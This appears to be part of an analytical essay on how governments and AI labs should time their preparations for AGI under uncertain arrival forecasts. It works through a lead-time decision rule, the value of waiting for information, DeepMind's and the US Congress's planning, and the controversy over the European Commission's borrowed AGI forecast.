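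Write L for the lead time and F(t) for the probability that AGI arrives within t years. Starting now is better than starting next year if

cost of starting a year early < [F(L + 1) − F(L)] × loss that the preparation would avoid.

If being ready would avoid €1 billion of harm, starting now is worthwhile as long as the early start costs less than about €100 million. That cost includes only the extra expense of acting sooner, such as interest, staff taken from other work, and the risk of building something that soon becomes out of date, because the government pays for the preparation itself either way.

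This rule does not use the median. Two forecasters who agree on the chances of arrival within three years and within four should give the same advice about starting this year or next, even if one has a median of 6 years and the other a median of 15. Two forecasters with the same median can also give different advice. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5 instead of 1, the median is still 6 years, but the chance of being too late is 8% for a start now and 21% for a start next year. This more confident forecaster sees less risk of being late but has a stronger reason to start now, because a year's delay adds 13 percentage points of risk instead of 10.

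The table applies the rule to other lead times, using the original forecaster.

| Lead time | Chance of being too late, starting now | Chance of being too late, starting in a year | Most that an early start is worth, as a share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 14% | 10% |
| 3 years | 24% | 34% | 10% |
| 5 years | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| 10 years | 70% | 73% | 3% |
| 15 years | 82% | 84% | 2% |

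Preparation that takes ten years will probably finish too late, and starting it a year sooner helps little. It may still be worth doing, because it has a 30% chance of being ready in time. Starting promptly helps most with work that takes about one to three years, since that work would finish around the forecaster's most likely arrival date.

A planner who accepts only a 10% chance of being too late has to be ready within 1.7 years, so preparation that takes three years should have started more than a year ago. The only remedy left is to prepare faster. Cutting the preparation time from three years to two lowers the chance of being too late from 24% to 14%, the same reduction as starting a year earlier would have given.

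Interest alone is rarely a good reason to delay. Suppose the three-year preparation costs €100 million. It has a 76% chance of being ready in time, so it is worth doing only if it would avoid a loss of at least €132 million. If it is worth doing, starting now instead of next year is worth at least €13 million. Waiting saves only about €9 million. About €5 million of that is interest at 5%, and the rest is the average saving from the 4% chance that AGI arrives within the year and the government never spends the money.

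The rule also assumes that unfinished work is worthless. If each third of the work gave a third of the protection, a year's head start would be worth about 9% of the loss avoided, so the advice would hardly change.

### Waiting for information

Waiting makes sense if it may bring news that would change the plan, but a year without AGI is not such news. A three-year preparation that starts today has a 24% chance of being too late. If a year passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, a preparation that starts then has a 32% chance. After another year the figure is 34%, and it stays close to a third for several years, so a government that keeps postponing by a year will not see the risk fall.

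News about whether the preparation would work is more useful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the government will learn within a year that its €100 million preparation suits the wrong kind of AI and would protect nobody. Waiting then saves €20 million on average. Starting now helps only in the other 80% of cases, so it is worth 0.8 × 10%, or about 8%, of the loss avoided. Ignoring interest, the government should start now if that loss is above about €250 million and otherwise wait.

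The government may be able to avoid this choice by splitting the work. It might spend €10 million in the first year on drafting rules, hiring and applying for permits, and the other €90 million on construction afterwards. If bad news arrives during the first year, the government loses €10 million instead of €100 million, so starting now wastes only €2 million on average. Starting early is then worthwhile if the preparation would avoid a loss of more than €25 million, as any project worth its €100 million cost would.

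Taking the cheap, reversible steps first works only if they are also the slow ones. A quick step can usually wait for evidence, even if it is expensive or hard to undo. Emergency spending, for example, can wait if the government already has the legal power to spend and a list of what to buy. The hard decisions are about steps that are both slow and irreversible, such as a law that would lock in today's leading companies.

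Ord, in the Forethought essay, thinks uncertainty about the arrival date is unlikely to clear up until AGI is upon us, when only hasty and blunt responses will remain. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that waiting for experts to agree is not viable. Both arguments concern the date, but governments may learn much sooner which tests catch dangerous models or which retraining schemes help people find jobs, and that evidence is worth waiting for.

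Planners can also leave some problems to later AI systems, which may solve them faster than people could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists cases where this would be a mistake, including challenges that arise early, opportunities that close early, and work with long time lags.

### The costs of preparing too early

People who urge governments to plan for an early date usually argue that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues describe both errors. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and governments may regulate in a panic. If it does not arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for test facilities, technical staff and monitoring, all of which are useful anyway.

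However, money and attention spent on a distant possibility are not available for present problems. Premature rules may also do harm that is hard to see. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up, and obstacles to open-source work would concentrate power in a few laboratories. Rules might also hamper defensive uses of AI or discourage research, and "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". Sarma and colleagues add that, taken to extremes, the argument from asymmetric losses can justify almost any amount of precaution.

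Under the lead-time rule, a planner who puts the cost of an AI catastrophe at €10 trillion and treats all of it as the loss avoided will value an early start at up to €1 trillion, so every proposal passes. But no single preparation avoids the whole catastrophe. A licensing rule that lowered its probability by one percentage point would avoid an expected loss of €100 billion, so a year's head start would be worth up to €10 billion. A badly designed rule could cost an economy that much. The dispute is often more about how much good a particular measure would do than about when AI will arrive.

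Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, and distinguish these from measures that make sense only on certain timelines. Expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are useful on any timeline. In terms of the rule, starting on these early loses almost nothing, because they have other uses in the meantime. Strict near-term safety requirements assume that AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes that it is not. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state such assumptions openly and revisit them. They also match different policies to different evidence.

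| Policy | When to act | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model shows a dangerous capability, even before its release | Access to unreleased models and staff able to test them |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the forecast | Steady funding, since stopping and restarting is costly |
| Jobs, education and welfare | When effects on employment, wages or productivity appear | Money for unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |

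Waiting for evidence works only if the warning precedes the harm by at least the time still needed to prepare. If mass layoffs follow the first clear signs by 18 months and a new benefit system takes three years to set up, the system will be 18 months late. If the government has already done two years of the work, the system will be ready six months early. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about welfare, which needs years of legislation and administrative work before it can begin. For security, they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, since an unneeded test facility is a much smaller loss than a dangerous capability that catches the government unprepared.

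They suggest that governments should reconsider longer timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Outsiders would struggle to verify the second development because AI companies hold the best data. Anthropic has described to investors the share of code that AI writes, but coding is only part of research.

Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that would trigger a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that people can't specify good thresholds in advance and will dispute what a result means when it comes.

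Leaving every response open carries a risk. Ord expects many ministers who hear that the date is uncertain to pick whichever credible timeline suits them. A government could instead commit to a formal review whenever an indicator passes a set level, and decide its response then. It would have to count the months spent debating that response as part of the lead time.

### Preparations that pay off late

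Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He also wants some effort to go into work that is useful only if AGI comes late.

Some of the most valuable work, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students, takes years. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book, but now considers that a mistake.

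The discount depends on the forecast. The invented forecaster sees a 43% chance of arrival within five years, so the book keeps 57% of its value. For this forecaster, it is worth writing only if it would do at least 1.75 times as much good as something that pays off immediately. On Ord's figures, the threshold is 1.25 times. Ord adds that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which also favours quick projects. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time.

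A later arrival would also change which plans are useful. By 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may have its own advanced chip industry, and high unemployment may have made much stricter regulation popular. Ord therefore advises people who take late dates seriously to invest less in plans that depend on today's politicians and executives. He also advises them to avoid statements that would damage their own credibility if AGI took longer.

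Ord suspects that people working on AI risk put too much of their effort into preparing for early arrival, though he admits it is hard to know everything the field is doing. People who expect AGI sooner reply that work on early arrival does more good because fewer people are working on the problem now, the next few years are easier to predict, and an early arrival would be more dangerous. They also think preparations for an early date mostly remain useful if the date is late, while the reverse is less often true.

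Much of this disagreement comes from different probability estimates. As a rough rule, a field might divide its effort in proportion to the probability of each case times how much an hour of work achieves in it. Suppose both sides agree that work aimed at arrival within five years achieves three times as much per hour. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, that case should get 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43% of the effort. With a 50% chance, it should get 75%. If the field actually spent 60% of its effort on early arrival, it would be over-hedging by the first estimate and under-hedging by the second.

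Other critics think the field hedges in the wrong way. Some say that researchers put too much effort into making AI safe and too little into slowing it down, which would help most if AGI is close. Others complain that people treat the median date as a deadline, so they drop projects that would have had their greatest effect around 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which are often worse. This seems clearly a mistake whatever probabilities one assigns, since half of the distribution lies after the median.

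### Two plans and their timing assumptions

Google DeepMind's safety research assumes it is plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, though Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that they are highly uncertain about the date. They define powerful AI as a system that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

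Most of the forecasts Shah and colleagues cite were much later. Ajeya Cotra's revised median was 2040, a model by Tom Davidson gave 2043, and the AI Impacts survey gave 2047. An estimate by Davidson that ignored the details of AI development gave only an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. A laboratory that planned around these medians would have expected 15 years or more to prepare. Shah and colleagues planned around the early end of the range because safety measures would be of little use if they arrived after the system they were meant to control.

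"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", from Google DeepMind, deals with uncertain timelines by keeping the lead time for safety measures short. Its "anytime" approach relies on measures that developers can quickly add to the way they already build AI. When forecasts show that a model is likely to reach a dangerous level of capability, the company can prepare the relevant measures in time. The approach assumes that capabilities will not jump suddenly without a matching increase in computing power and research effort, so developers can find flaws in their methods as they go. It allows for progress that is fast in calendar time.

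The plan leaves out slower research. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some foundational work could bring greater safety benefits but might take many years, and that the quicker methods have "rough edges". These priorities are sensible for a company that may need safeguards at short notice. But if every laboratory made the same choice, nobody would do the slow work, which is what worries Ord. Universities and public funders are better placed to do or fund this work, since they do not have to release a model next year.

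The United States Congress has named no arrival date in its planning for advanced AI. Its annual defence act, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 2026. The committee must analyse where AI is heading "across multiple time horizons", including the possibility of AGI, and develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced systems. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

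Quarterly meetings suit a fast-moving subject, and looking at several horizons avoids planning for a single year. But the committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027, and the invented forecaster thinks there is about a 95% chance that AGI will arrive later. Congress can extend the mandate, and a good strategy would remain useful after the committee ends. Without an extension, though, the Pentagon would lose its regular review just as the early forecast dates began to arrive.

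### The European Commission's forecast

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). On 20 May she attributed the forecast to the Commission. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

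The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to trace the claim. The Commission's sources were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Combs reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025). In November more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement and urged her to seek impartial evidence. They wrote that the executives' claims were "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science".

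A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson added, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios".

The reply explains planning better than the speech did, although "we expect this to happen already next year" sounds like a prediction. Nobody can settle whether it came true, because nobody had defined "approach human reasoning". AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the forecast looks better now than its critics probably expected. The sourcing was still poor. The Commission could have cited surveys and forecasting platforms, and within about three months it was stating other people's expectation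 as its own.

Von der Leyen's argument for a more flexible budget did not depend on the early date. The EU allocates 90% of its long-term budget in advance, and less than 4% had been available for responding to surprises. A seven-year budget needs room for change if there is a fair chance of transformative AI during those years, and even the AI Impacts survey had given a 10% chance by 2027. A forecast of "perhaps within this budget, perhaps decades later" would have supported the same request and given the scientists less to object to.

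Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that speculation of this kind has costs. They were among the more than 200 people who had signed the letter by then. They point to a Commission project to use generative AI, which will cost about €7 million over three years, and to the EU's plan to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres already used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. Planners who expect AGI soon may underestimate this kind of spending and electricity use. But governments could also want chatbots and data centres for today's AI, so the examples do not show how much of the spending came from a belief in early AGI.

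### Correcting for a source's shading

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifts in published AGI dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. Even if that is true, planners would still not know how many years to add to a date from a source with a commercial interest.

Planners often do not need to correct a forecast for shading. Suppose that starting a three-year preparation a year early would cost 2% of the loss it would avoid, and that a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival in the year when the early start would matter. The early start is worthwhile unless shading has inflated that chance more than fivefold. If the early start would cost 8% of the loss, a modest exaggeration could reverse the decision, and the planner should examine the source more closely. Working out the break-even probability first shows which forecasts need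 checking.

If a prediction needs correcting, giving it less weight is safer than moving its date. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 24% chance of AGI within three years, and then hears a company leader predict that it will arrive in that time. If AGI is that close, perhaps 90% of company leaders would say so. If it is not, perhaps 75% would say so anyway, because they profit from predicting early dates or because optimists tend to run AI companies. The prediction is then only 1.2 times as likely if AGI is close as if it is not, so it raises the planner's estimate from 24% to 28%.

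Three such leaders should not count as three independent sources, because they share the same incentives and much of the same evidence. Suppose the planner did treat them as independent experts with no commercial stake, and assumed that only 30% of such experts would name such a date if AGI were not close. Each statement would then be three times as likely if AGI is close as if it is not, and the three together would raise the estimate to 90%. The Commission relied on three executives, and its "we expect" is closer to treating them as independent experts.

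A company leader's early date for AGI is weak evidence that AGI is close, and discounting it does not justify assuming that AGI is far away. The scientists' letter gave the Commission a reason to look elsewhere for a forecast, but not to go back to 2050.

The planner should also check whether the forecaster has already corrected for exaggeration. Kokotajlo's August forecast, for example, assumed a smaller speed-up than Anthropic's staff had reported, so a planner who moves the forecast date later because the staff exaggerate would be correcting for the same bias twice. Forecasts on Metaculus raise a similar problem, since many users have presumably already discounted what executives say.

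If a forecaster has labelled a date as a 25% quantile, a planner can use it as one point on the distribution. If the date has no label, the planner has to ask what it represents or risk adding a safety margin to a date that already includes one. The planner should count the loss from being late only once, when comparing the cost of starting early with the loss it would avoid.
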